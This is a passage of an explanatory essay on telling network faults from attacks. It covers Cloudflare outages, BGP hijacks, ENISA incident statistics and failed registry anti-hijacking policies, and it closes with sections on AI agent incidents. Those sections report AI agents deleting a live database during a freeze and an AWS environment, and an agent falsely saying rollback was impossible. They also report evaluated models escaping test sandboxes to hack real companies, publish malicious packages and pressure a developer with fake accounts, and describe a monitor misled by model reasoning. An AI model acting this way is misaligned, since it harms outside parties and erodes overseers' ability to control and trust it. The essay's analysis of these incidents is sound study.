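Cloudflare's engineers began investigating at 11:32 and were confident by 13:37 that the feature file had triggered the outage. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The correct diagnosis took about two hours, though Cloudflare doesn't say how much the attack theory delayed it.

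On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the oversized file caused no crash, but every visitor received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many genuine visitors, and they too could easily have mistaken the fault for an attack by bots.

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare attributed it to configuration changes intended to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Like CrowdStrike's update and the Bot Management file, the changes were defences against attackers. Companies want to deploy such defences everywhere as fast as possible, which leaves little time to notice a mistake before it spreads.

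### The hijack that did not cause an outage

Four months before the Bot Management failure, Cloudflare had another outage, which coincided with a real hijack. Its free service at 1.1.1.1, which translates website names into IP addresses, became unreachable for 62 minutes starting at 21:52 UTC on 14 July 2025. For many users, almost nothing on the internet worked during that time.

Catchpoint, a monitoring company, blamed a BGP hijack after seeing the routes for 1.1.1.0/24 disappear and a new one appear with AS4755, Tata Communications' Indian network, as its origin. It described this as tampering and wrote that Tata had taken 1.1.1.1 "off the map". The suspicion was reasonable because Cloudflare had attributed problems with 1.1.1.1 in June 2024 to both a hijack and a route leak, although those had affected only a small number of users.

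Cloudflare (2025) gave a different explanation the next day in *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on July 14, 2025*:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June, 17:38 | An engineer accidentally links 1.1.1.1's prefixes to a service that is not yet in use |
| 14 July, 21:48 | A change to the unused service triggers a worldwide update, and Cloudflare's data centres start to withdraw the prefixes |
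| 21:52 | Traffic to 1.1.1.1 begins to fall |
| 21:54 | AS4755's route for 1.1.1.0/24 becomes visible |
| 22:01 | Cloudflare's alarms go off |
| 22:20 | Engineers restore the old configuration |
| 22:54 | Traffic returns to normal |

The error did no harm for more than five weeks because the new service had no locations. On 14 July somebody added an offline test location to the service. Cloudflare's systems then treated that location as the only place that should announce 1.1.1.1 and withdrew the routes everywhere else.

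The withdrawals began six minutes before AS4755's route became visible, which is strong evidence that the hijack did not cause the outage. The affected addresses are also evidence against it, because Cloudflare lost 1.0.0.0/24 and several other prefixes as well, but reported AS4755's announcement only for 1.1.1.0/24. A hijack would not normally make the victim's own route disappear, and many networks would have kept using that route, as they did during the China Telecom incident.

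In its analysis of the July outage, ThousandEyes (2025) also reported what looked like a hijack. AS4755's announcement was indeed a hijack, and Bhatia (2025), in *Cloudflare DNS outage & BGP route hijack*, explains why hardly anyone had seen it earlier. Tata's international network, AS6453, treats both AS4755 and Cloudflare as customers, so it would normally give their routes the same preference. As long as Cloudflare's route existed, AS4755's was unlikely to appear outside India, and most public collectors elsewhere would have missed it. When Cloudflare's route vanished, routers switched to AS4755's. Bhatia found the announcement in records from a collector at an exchange in Chennai.

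Cloudflare said that it was following up with Tata, so the reason for AS4755's announcement was still unknown. An accident seems likely, because engineers had often used 1.1.1.1 as a dummy address inside their own networks before Cloudflare launched its service in 2018, and an old test route could have leaked. An attacker would also have had little reason to announce a route that most networks would ignore unless Cloudflare happened to fail.

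### Attacks that looked like faults

Attacks are also sometimes mistaken for accidents. On 3 January 2024, customers of Orange España, one of Spain's largest internet providers, lost access to much of the internet for several hours, and Orange's traffic fell by about half. The company's routers were still announcing its prefixes correctly, but other networks had started to reject the announcements.

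An intruder had logged in to Orange's account at RIPE NCC, the registry that manages addresses in Europe, and used it to publish signed records naming another network as the rightful origin of some of Orange's prefixes. Networks that used origin validation, a defence against false routes, then treated Orange's genuine routes as hijacks and discarded them.

From the routing archives and signed records alone, an investigator could easily have blamed a clerical error, because operators sometimes enter the wrong AS number in their own records, with the same result. The intruder settled the matter by boasting about the intrusion on X, formerly Twitter, with screenshots from inside the account. Orange confirmed the same day that someone had gained improper access. The screenshots made this claim of responsibility far stronger than the one in the GoDaddy case, because an uninvolved stranger could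 not easily have produced them. The security company Hudson Rock later traced the password, "ripeadmin", to malware on an Orange employee's computer.

An attacker who says less can remain unnoticed for much longer. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, more than 600,000 home and office routers permanently stopped working. They belonged to customers of a single American provider, which reporters later identified as Windstream. Customers complained of a steady red light, and the company sent them replacements. A faulty update would have been a natural explanation, since the failures affected one provider and a few models of router within three days.

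Seven months later, researchers at Lumen, another American carrier, reported that malware had infected the routers and that someone had deliberately destroyed them with an update. The researchers had been studying the malware when they noticed that about half of the provider's modems had vanished from internet scans. They did not identify the attacker or a motive.

Operators are more likely to correct themselves when they mistake a fault for an attack than when they mistake an attack for a fault. An operator that wrongly suspects an attack still has a broken service, so its engineers keep looking until they find the fault. If it wrongly suspects a fault, new equipment or a restored configuration may get the service running again, leaving little reason to look further. Attacks mistaken for faults are therefore probably undercounted more than faults mistaken for attacks.

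### What usually causes outages

Official statistics can help investigators decide how suspicious to be at the start. Telecom companies in the European Union must report serious incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents, of which 178 were service outages. The percentages of user-hours and the averages in this table are calculated from the report's totals.

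| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost (millions) | Share of user-hours | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% | 12.3 |

Analysts calculate an incident's user-hours by multiplying the number of affected users by its duration in hours. An outage affecting a million people for ten hours counts as much as a hundred outages each affecting 50,000 people for two hours. In 2024, natural phenomena caused fewer incidents than system failures or human errors but accounted for the most user-hours, because floods and storms cut off large areas for a long time.

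An incident picked at random from the year's reports has an 8% chance of being malicious. A customer who has just lost service is more likely to be in a large outage than a small one, so the better starting estimate is 11%, the malicious share of user-hours.

Hackers were responsible for few of the 15 malicious incidents. Seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft. Arson accounted for about half of the user-hours lost to malicious action. Over the longer period from 2012 to 2024, however, denial-of-service attacks made up nearly half of the malicious incidents, which were 6% of the 1,930 total.

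The categories depend on judgements about intent and blame. Naydenov and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving cut cables, including 14 classed as human error, seven as malicious action and others as natural phenomena. A broken cable looks much the same in an operator's alarms whether a digger, a vandal or a storm cut it. Faulty software changes are also split between two categories, with 341 million user-hours under human error and 183 million under system failure. Counting them all as human error would raise that category's total to about 585 million and reduce system failure to about 365 million.

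A few large events can change which cause accounts for the most lost user-hours from one year to the next. System failures were the most common cause in every year from 2012 to 2024, but they accounted for 88% of lost user-hours in 2023 and only 31% in 2024. For 2021, ENISA attributed 90% of lost user-hours to human error and 7% to system failures. Facebook's outage that October may explain much of the human error share. If 400 million people lost one app for six hours, that would come to 2.4 billion user-hours, nearly half of the year's total of 5.1 billion. ENISA's figures don't name companies, so outsiders can't confirm this.

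The April blackout similarly accounted for most of the subscribers affected by security incidents in Portugal in 2025, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026), which gives the telecom regulator's total as 14.6 million. Telecom statistics count the blackout as a power failure, and would have done so even if saboteurs had caused it.

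Figures for all sectors, which include hospitals, banks and public offices as well as telecoms, seem to tell a more alarming story. ENISA recorded 1,954 incidents in 2025. Malicious actions contributed to 941 of them (48%), compared with 447 for system failures (23%) and 313 for human error (16%). Measured in user-hours, malicious actions accounted for only 9% and system failures for 77%. (An incident can have several causes, so these shares can overlap.)

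The gap is so wide because many attacks don't interrupt a service. The 110 intrusions in the 2025 data together caused the loss of about 81,000 user-hours, while ten failures of ageing hardware caused the loss of 78 million. The difference was even larger in the first quarter of 2026, when malicious actions contributed to 41% of incidents but system failures accounted for more than 99% of the user-hours lost, almost all of them in banking. A single very large report, or a mistake in one, could produce a result like that.

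Malicious actions had been less common than system failures in the all-sector data until 2025. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, complains in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that ENISA published the figures without explaining the sudden change. He thinks a new EU reporting law, which took effect at different times in different countries, probably influenced the result. In Austria's data, malicious incidents made up a much higher share of voluntary reports than of compulsory ones. A country that persuaded its organisations to report many small attacks could therefore have shifted the EU total without any rise in attacks.

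The telecom figures are the better guide to the cause of a sudden large outage, because nearly all the incidents they cover were outages. But they are only accurate if someone found the right cause of each incident. If a European provider had replaced 600,000 dead routers without discovering the malware, its report would presumably have been classified as a system failure.

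## Who may rule that a hijack was deliberate

ENISA's yearly statistics depend on somebody judging whether each incident was malicious, but a wrong label there harms no particular company. A formal ruling that a named network hijacked addresses on purpose could put its operator out of business. In 2019 Carlos Friaças and Jordi Palet Martinez, with various co-authors, asked all five regional address registries to adopt a procedure for making such rulings.

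The most detailed version was proposal 2019-03 at RIPE, the open community that sets address policy for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. RIPE NCC, a membership association, carries out those policies. RIPE NCC's contracts didn't forbid hijacking, according to a June 2018 message quoted in *Hijacking* (Guilmette, 2018), a post to a RIPE mailing list. The proposal would have made deliberate hijacking a policy violation. RIPE NCC would not have closed a member's account over a single violation, but it could have done so after repeated ones and taken back the member's addresses.

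### The test for accident

The RIPE NCC proposal *Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation* (2019) assumes that experts can tell accidental hijacks from deliberate ones using "available routing datasets". It lists four things to examine: how long the hijack lasted, whether it recurred, what goals it might have served and how large the address blocks were. It adds that an accidentally hijacked prefix or AS number usually looks very similar to one the announcer holds.

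If the hijacked prefix resembled one of the announcer's own, the experts could check whether both were in the routing tables at the same time. A typing error often replaces the right prefix with the wrong one, so the right one should be missing. The proposal sensibly warned that finding both would not prove intent, since an operator might mistype the prefix on one router but not another.

The proposal gave no thresholds or weights for any of these signs, and all of them have exceptions, such as FaleMais's typo, which lasted four weeks. Goals are the hardest to judge. Pakistan Telecom clearly meant its route to block YouTube, but probably only within Pakistan, so a panel limited to "accidental" or "deliberate" would have had no good answer.

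The proposal would have required panels to dismiss any case that was strictly about a route leak. It did not define a leak, so whether a panel heard a case like China Telecom's in 2010 could have depended on the definition it used. An operator who leaked routes on purpose would have avoided a ruling.

Panels also could not find intent if the accused network showed that someone else had manipulated its equipment, for example by breaking into its routers. This would protect a company like NexonHost if intruders were behind the 2026 hijack of Softaculous's addresses, but only if the company had good enough records to prove this.

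One network could also frame another by announcing a hijack with the other's number as the origin, as Servin (2019) pointed out in *Los secuestros BGP constituyen una violación de las políticas*, a message to the Latin American registry's policy list. He thought it possible to gather evidence of who was really responsible, but laborious and probably expensive.

### From report to ruling

A case would have gone through these stages:

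1. An affected network files a report. It must either hold the hijacked addresses or AS number, or have received the false route. Evidence more than six months old is inadmissible.
2. RIPE NCC checks that the report is complete and notifies the accused network, which can respond with evidence of its own.
3. At least three experts, drawn at random from a pool and kept anonymous, examine the case. They must agree unanimously to find intent. If they don't finish within six weeks of the report, the case lapses.
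4. The accused has four weeks to object to the findings, and the experts have two weeks to consider the objections. They then publish their report.
5. The accused has two weeks to appeal. A second panel has four weeks to review the case and must also be unanimous. Neither the accuser nor RIPE NCC can appeal.
6. After a two-week public consultation, all the experts must ratify the ruling.

If every stage took its full time, a contested case would last 18 weeks, or 20 if the consultation waited for the appeal.

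The procedure strongly favours the accused. Palet Martinez (2019), in *New Policy Proposal Received*, explained that any doubt among the experts would prevent a finding of intent. Some invented figures show what this costs. Suppose each expert would recognise 80% of deliberate hijacks and wrongly condemn 5% of accidents, and that their judgements are independent:

| | Deliberate hijacks found | Accidents wrongly condemned |
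|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 1 in 20 |
| One panel of three | 51% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Two panels of three | 26% | 1 in 64 million |

In practice the experts would study the same archives and share many assumptions, so their judgments would not be independent. They would agree more often than the table implies, whether they were right or wrong. For example, a well-forged origin could mislead all six.

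The six-month limit would also have weakened recurrence as evidence of intent. Recurrence is one of the better signs, but it is most convincing over a long period, and a panel judging Bitcanal in 2018 could have considered only a small part of its record. Earlier rulings against the same member could have accumulated, but only if victims had reported each hijack in time.

### The objections and the authors' replies

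One objection was that a single wrongful accusation would be worse than letting a hundred hijackers go. Taken literally, this sets a standard of proof. If *p* is the probability that the hijack was deliberate, a panel should condemn the network only when:

```
p × 1  >  (1 − p) × 100,   so   p > 100/101, or about 99%
```

The authors replied that nearly every legal system accepts this principle and still has laws. That is true, but courts can order searches and seize servers, as they did in the 3ve case, while a panel would have had only public records and whatever the parties chose to hand over. In *2019-03 Review Phase*, Clayton (2019) wanted RIPE to drop the proposal because of the technical difficulties the experts would face. He pointed to the Adconion prosecution as a sign that law enforcement does act on hijacking, though slowly, and the first guilty pleas in that case came almost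 three years later.

Critics also said that a registry is not a routing police force. The authors answered that nobody would dictate how members ran their networks, but that a registry should be free to stop dealing with companies that hijack addresses. In *Board Rejects "ARIN-prop-266"* (2019), Curran, the chief executive of ARIN, the North American registry, disagreed, writing that address holders receive exclusive rights only within the registry. Each internet provider decides which routes it announces and accepts, and ARIN can't grant rights over something it doesn't control. He acknowledged that members could change their contracts to forbid hijacking.

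A third objection was that the policy would not affect the worst offenders. DeLong (2019), in *Open Petition for ARIN-prop-266*, argued that people who hijack repeatedly are seldom registry members and usually operate under fraudulently obtained AS numbers. AS214432, which posed as NTT in 2026, partly fits that description. Closing an account opened under a false identity may achieve little if the hijacker can open another.

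The most damaging objection concerned legal liability. In its own analysis, RIPE NCC predicted that clear evidence of intent would exist in only a limited number of cases. The experts would often have to rely on assumptions, and companies they named could sue over damage to their reputations. The proposers suggested insurance, which would have paid for lawsuits without making a wrong finding less likely. RIPE NCC also noted that one public website had listed about 400 possible hijacks involving the region's AS numbers in six months, or roughly two a day. It expected fewer reports than that, but if two cases opened every day and each took six weeks, about 84 would be open at once, with 252 places on panels to fill.

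RIPE NCC's executive board said the proposal would expose the association to "unacceptable liability risks" and that the board was unlikely to let it take effect, even if the community approved it. Its proposers withdrew it on 2 October 2019 because, according to Schmidt (2019) in *2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn*, they could not resolve the concerns about liability. They did not concede that experts could not judge intent, but the difficulty of judging intent adds to the liability problem, because a finding that rests on assumptions is harder to defend in court.

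### What happened in the other regions

None of the parallel proposals succeeded.

| Registry | Region | Outcome | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIN | United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean | Board rejected it, 20 June 2019 | Outside the registry's scope |
| APNIC | Asia-Pacific | Chairs refused it, 9 August 2019 | Outside the policy group's charter |
| LACNIC | Latin America and the Caribbean | Abandoned, 30 September 2019 | Nobody could prove intent |
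| RIPE NCC | Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia | Withdrawn, 2 October 2019 | Legal liability |
| AFRINIC | Africa | No consensus on 19 June 2019, later expired | The registry had no means of enforcement |

ARIN's advisory council had already judged the proposal out of scope, and its authors successfully petitioned for the board to review that decision. ARIN's *Board of Trustees Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a unanimous vote against them. Curran told the board that the proposal would significantly expand ARIN's role into routing enforcement and would probably require a contract change that most of the community would dislike. Friaças and Palet's *Resource Hijacking is an APNIC Policy Violation* (2019) reproduces the reply from the Asia-Pacific chairs, who called hijacking a major problem but turned the proposal away after nine days.

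In Africa, AFRINIC (2019) recorded some statements against the proposal at its meeting in Kampala and none in favour. A month later, AFRINIC's staff listed no legal concerns and expected no significant impact (*Staff Assessment*, 2019). RIPE NCC had foreseen lawsuits, extra staff and costly insurance from a very similar text. The law may differ between the regions, but AFRINIC's two-page assessment doesn't discuss the question, so it is weak evidence that the risk was small.

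The Latin American version, *Resource Hijacking is a Policy Violation* (Friacas, Palet Martinez and Frediani, 2019), would have provided for a warning in unclear cases, which experts could take into account if the behaviour continued. This is useful because it builds a record without requiring a finding of intent. LACNIC's staff objected that intent was "impossible" to prove, since an operator could always claim a mistake. That overstates the difficulty, given BackConnect's admission and the forged letters in the Adconion indictment, but such evidence is rare.

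Nothing equivalent seems to have replaced the proposals by late 2026. The closest successor is a draft that Denis Walker posted to RIPE's security working group that August, which covers attacks, phishing, malware and spam rather than hijacking. It is meant to avoid judgement altogether. RIPE NCC would act if a member's prefix stayed on an approved blocklist, such as one of Spamhaus's, for 14 days in a row. The member would then have 14 working days to fix the problem. If it did nothing, RIPE NCC would freeze the member's control over its signed routing records and publicly mark it as non-compliant.

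A fixed threshold would be easier to apply than a test of motive, but it would move the judgement to whoever compiles the blocklist. Walker claimed that the threshold would catch only intentional abuse, but a neglected network can also stay on a list for two weeks. In the same discussion, Serge Droz recalled a Swiss internet provider that had no working contact address for complaints and fixed the problem after blocking alerted it. Nisbet (2026), a co-chair of the group, invited Walker to submit the draft formally.

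### Acting without a finding of intent

Network operators can usually respond to a hijack without knowing why it happened. To reject a false route, a provider needs to know only that the holder of the addresses didn't authorise it, and origin validation can often establish that automatically. For example, PCCW would have been right to stop the false route for YouTube whether it was accidental or deliberate.

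LACNIC's incident response team receives reports under the neutral heading "unauthorized prefix advertising" and avoids the word "hijacking" until there is evidence of malice. It received 21 reports from January 2017 to March 2019 and counted 20 as solved. In the other case the operator never replied, but the announcement was withdrawn. The sample is small, and some of the announcements might have ended anyway, but a quick request often seems to be enough to resolve the incident.

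LACNIC's staff asked readers to imagine applying the proposed timetable, which ran to weeks, to the YouTube case, which lasted hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the panels were meant to judge hijacks afterwards and the proposal called for notifying the networks involved as soon as possible. But it does show that stopping a hijack is a separate task from punishing one, and that only punishment might require a finding about motive.

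Even punishment doesn't always require a ruling that a hijack was deliberate. A carrier can end service to a customer that keeps announcing other people's addresses after repeated warnings, as Bitcanal's carriers eventually did. The carrier has good reason to stop passing on the customer's routes even if the customer is incompetent rather than dishonest. Palet (2026), who co-wrote the 2019 proposals, mentioned filtering and public criticism as options for victims of network abuse when a registry won't act.

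Disconnection can harm innocent customers, so a carrier should normally try a narrower filter first. An operator can remove a mistaken filter within minutes, but a company may never recover from losing its addresses. The 99% standard is therefore far too strict for a temporary filter, though it may be reasonable for closing an account.

### How to word a finding

A public report should state separately what happened, who was responsible and what they intended, because the evidence for each usually differs in strength. Under proposal 2019-03, RIPE NCC would have dismissed a case if the panel found that the hijack was an accident, if one expert had doubts or if the panel ran out of time. A reader who saw only the word "dismissed" might have taken any of these outcomes for a finding of innocence. It is clearer to write "unknown" where the evidence is missing, and to say what further evidence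 would change the conclusion.

For the YouTube incident, a finding might read:

It is almost certain that from 18:47 to about 21:00 UTC on 24 February 2008, a route for 208.65.153.0/24, part of YouTube's address block, named AS17557 as its origin, and that AS3491 passed it on. Separate routing records from RIPE NCC and Renesys agree on this. Very likely, Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) created the route and let it leave its network, and PCCW (AS3491) failed to filter it. Pakistan Telecom almost certainly meant to block YouTube inside Pakistan, because the regulator had ordered it to, but it probably did not mean to block YouTube elsewhere. A router log showing that somebody had deliberately exported the route would reverse this last conclusion.

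## Failures caused by automation and AI agents

The finding on YouTube could rest on what people at Pakistan Telecom meant to do. They carried out an order, and their route spread further than the order required. In many newer failures, a program makes the last change without a person directly choosing it. Investigators then have to trace the change back to whoever wrote the program, ran it or gave it access. This is fairly easy with ordinary automation, which applies fixed rules. It is harder with AI agents because they choose their own steps towards a goal somebody has set, so an investigator may have to judge the agent's choices as well as its instructions.

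### The Miami route leak

On 22 January 2026 Cloudflare leaked other networks' routes from a router in Miami. It had been sending some traffic for its data centre in Bogotá through Miami, but recent upgrades had made the detour unnecessary. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that Cloudflare merged a change into its automation code at 19:52 UTC to stop announcing Bogotá's prefixes from Miami. At 20:25 the automation applied new settings to the router.

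The new settings removed a list of Bogotá's prefixes from several export rules. In simplified form, each rule changed like this:

```
Before:  announce a route if it is internal AND on Bogotá's list
After:   announce a route if it is internal
```

Deleting conditions from a rule makes it apply to more routes, although the change looked harmless because it only removed lines. To stop the announcements safely, the automation would have had to delete the whole rule. The "internal" condition matches any route learned from another router in the same network, even if the route first came from outside. The router therefore offered its neighbours in Miami every IPv6 prefix that Cloudflare distributes across its own backbone.

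One recorded path ended "3356 13335 32934". Cloudflare (AS13335) had taken a route from its peer Meta (AS32934) and passed it to Lumen (AS3356), one of its providers, which is a Type 4 leak. Herdes and Strickx call the incident a mixture of Types 3 and 4, but the routes they say went from peers to other peers would be Type 2.

The extra traffic congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta, so some of its customers' traffic was slow or never arrived. Cloudflare's firewalls accept only traffic for its own services and customers, so they discarded traffic for the networks whose routes had leaked, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak. Engineers began to investigate at 20:40. At 20:50 one of them reversed the change by hand, ending the 25-minute leak, and paused the automation so that it could not apply the faulty settings again.

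Any intention belonged to the people who changed the code. The software would have produced the same settings each time it ran on that code, and it could not check the result against the engineers' purpose. The deleted lines all name Bogotá's list, which is consistent with the engineers' stated purpose. A saboteur with access to the code could have made the same deletion, in which case the code's history should show who proposed and approved it.

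Outsiders can't see that history, but Cloudflare published the deleted lines and the resulting rule, and the leaked routes are in the public archives. Anyone who knows the router's software can check that the rule would export those routes. CANTV and China Telecom offered much less evidence. Cloudflare also admitted that a very similar fault caused an outage in 2020, which makes an accident a more likely explanation but reflects badly on its precautions.

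### The AWS outage and the Kiro agent

A coding agent takes a request, such as "fix this fault", and decides which commands to run. When it does damage, investigators need to explain separately the action it took, the permissions that allowed it, and the safeguard that should have stopped it, but people with something to lose from the incident tend to discuss only one of these.

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, deal with a problem. Its sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people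 and that AWS never published its internal report on the incident.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

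If the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion, both accounts can be true. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic remedy. A careful engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a different one.

"User error" is also a doubtful description of the permissions. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same access, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has an interest in the argument, calls this a structural decision. An investigator could test the claim by counting how many engineers had given an agent the same access. If only one had, Amazon's description would be fair, but if hundreds had, the fault would lie in company policy.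 According to Particle News, AWS later made peer review compulsory and gave staff more training, which suggests that it also saw a gap in its own procedures.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame one user's settings instead of the product. Its employees were under pressure to meet an internal target for 80% of developers to use AI every week, so any who resented the target had a reason to blame the tool. The Decoder reports that a senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and a second one, involving another Amazon agent, had been "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected any customer-facing service, and then called the newspaper's claim about it "entirely false". The two replies are consistent only if Amazon was denying that the incident affected customers, not that it happened.

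### The Replit database

The facts of an earlier case are less disputed. In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds programs from a user's written requests, deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, who was trying out Replit in a 12-day experiment.

In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent then told him a rollback could not recover the data, but that "the rollback did work". According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. To determine which, an investigator would have to find out what information the agent had about backups.

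The agent's explanation of the deletion is even weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the damage at 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reports. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but the experiment lasted 12 days and Lemkin recovered the data. A language model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. The record of the commands the agent ran would be a better source.

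Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Admitting the failure embarrassed Replit, but presenting it as one that new controls would prevent also helped the company. Lemkin gained an audience for a dramatic story, but Masad confirmed the deletion.

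| | AWS, December 2025 | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Deleted and rebuilt an environment, according to unnamed sources | Deleted a live database during a freeze |
| Permissions | The same as an engineer's, and broader than Amazon expected | Able to change the live database |
| Missing safeguard | A second person's approval | Separation of test and live data |
| Company's explanation | User error, not AI | A failure that should never have been possible |

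The freeze on Lemkin's project was only an instruction, so it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Removing the agent's access to the live database would have made the deletion impossible. A more serious group of incidents in 2026 also arose from the difference between telling a system something and making it true.

### Security tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's engineers concluded that the intruder had been looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, even though no person had chosen it as a target.

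Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident among runs that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

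All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's network. Anthropic used exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, and removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, as is standard in such tests. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

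| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did outside | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its target unreachable by mistake, and the command for giving up failed | Entered an outside system and read one person's information | Almost always assumed they belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the data, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the target | Copied users' data and, in one run, deleted an account | Recognised a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it |
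| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan involved a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Internal research model | Its target switched off automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one outside organisation's systems | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

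Meta and Google had similar cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. To divide the blame, an investigator would need to know each model's instructions and how it got internet access.

### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

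In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic still named the misconfiguration as the immediate cause but now also called the models' behaviour misaligned. The two faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

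The false instruction explains why Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation, but not why it continued to believe this. Early in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, it wrote in its reasoning that the registry's defences looked like those of the real internet. One step later it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be a genuine attack and "not okay", then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested this systematically. When scanners run by real security companies installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It also tried to find money to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an account, which would not normally be part of an exercise.

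Opus 4.7's reasoning described the company as real, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't excuse its actions. It wrongly assumed that a company it could reach, with the right name, must have agreed to take part, and it almost never questioned this. If it had been unsure of its authority, it could have stopped.

The setup was more to blame for the Opus 4.6 incident. That model tried to quit the task eight times, but the faulty command kept it running. It still should have considered more often whether the systems it entered belonged to strangers, but Anthropic finds this the least worrying of the four. The research model at least checked whether the internet was real and stopped when it recognised a company's name. Anthropic presented this in July as a hopeful sign, but when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model usually continued.

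Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, saying it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. An investigator should treat a model's written reasoning much like an operator's denial, as testimony to compare with other evidence. Anthropic ran experiments to test whether the models were confused or had reasoned their way around what they could tell was true.

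The September account deserves more trust than the first because it was worse for Anthropic. But the company was still investigating its own product, and it agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for a separate review.

### What it found about concealment

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies of Claude, and no goal beyond solving the exercise. The first finding is fairly strong, because the transcripts record each action a model took and would show an attempt to erase its traces regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

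Misleading reasoning is harder to rule out, and it can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the talk of a simulation that no harm was possible. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Investigators could make the same mistake if they read a model's explanation before looking at what the model did.

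The finding of "no concealment" in Anthropic's four incidents doesn't show that the model was honest in general, because a model that hides nothing from the people in charge may still deceive outsiders. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

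### What outside critics said

Outside commentators disagreed about whether to blame the model or the setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mainly blamed the model. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, his response to the July report, he argued that a model fails as soon as it attacks something it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. He also blamed Anthropic for leaving its models unsupervised.

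He overstated when he wrote that the test environment had been open to the internet 141,006 times. That was the number of runs in which Anthropic thought access had been possible. A more useful figure would be the number of runs in which a model actually had an open connection and could not finish its task, because readers could use it to work out how often such conditions led to a break-in. Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

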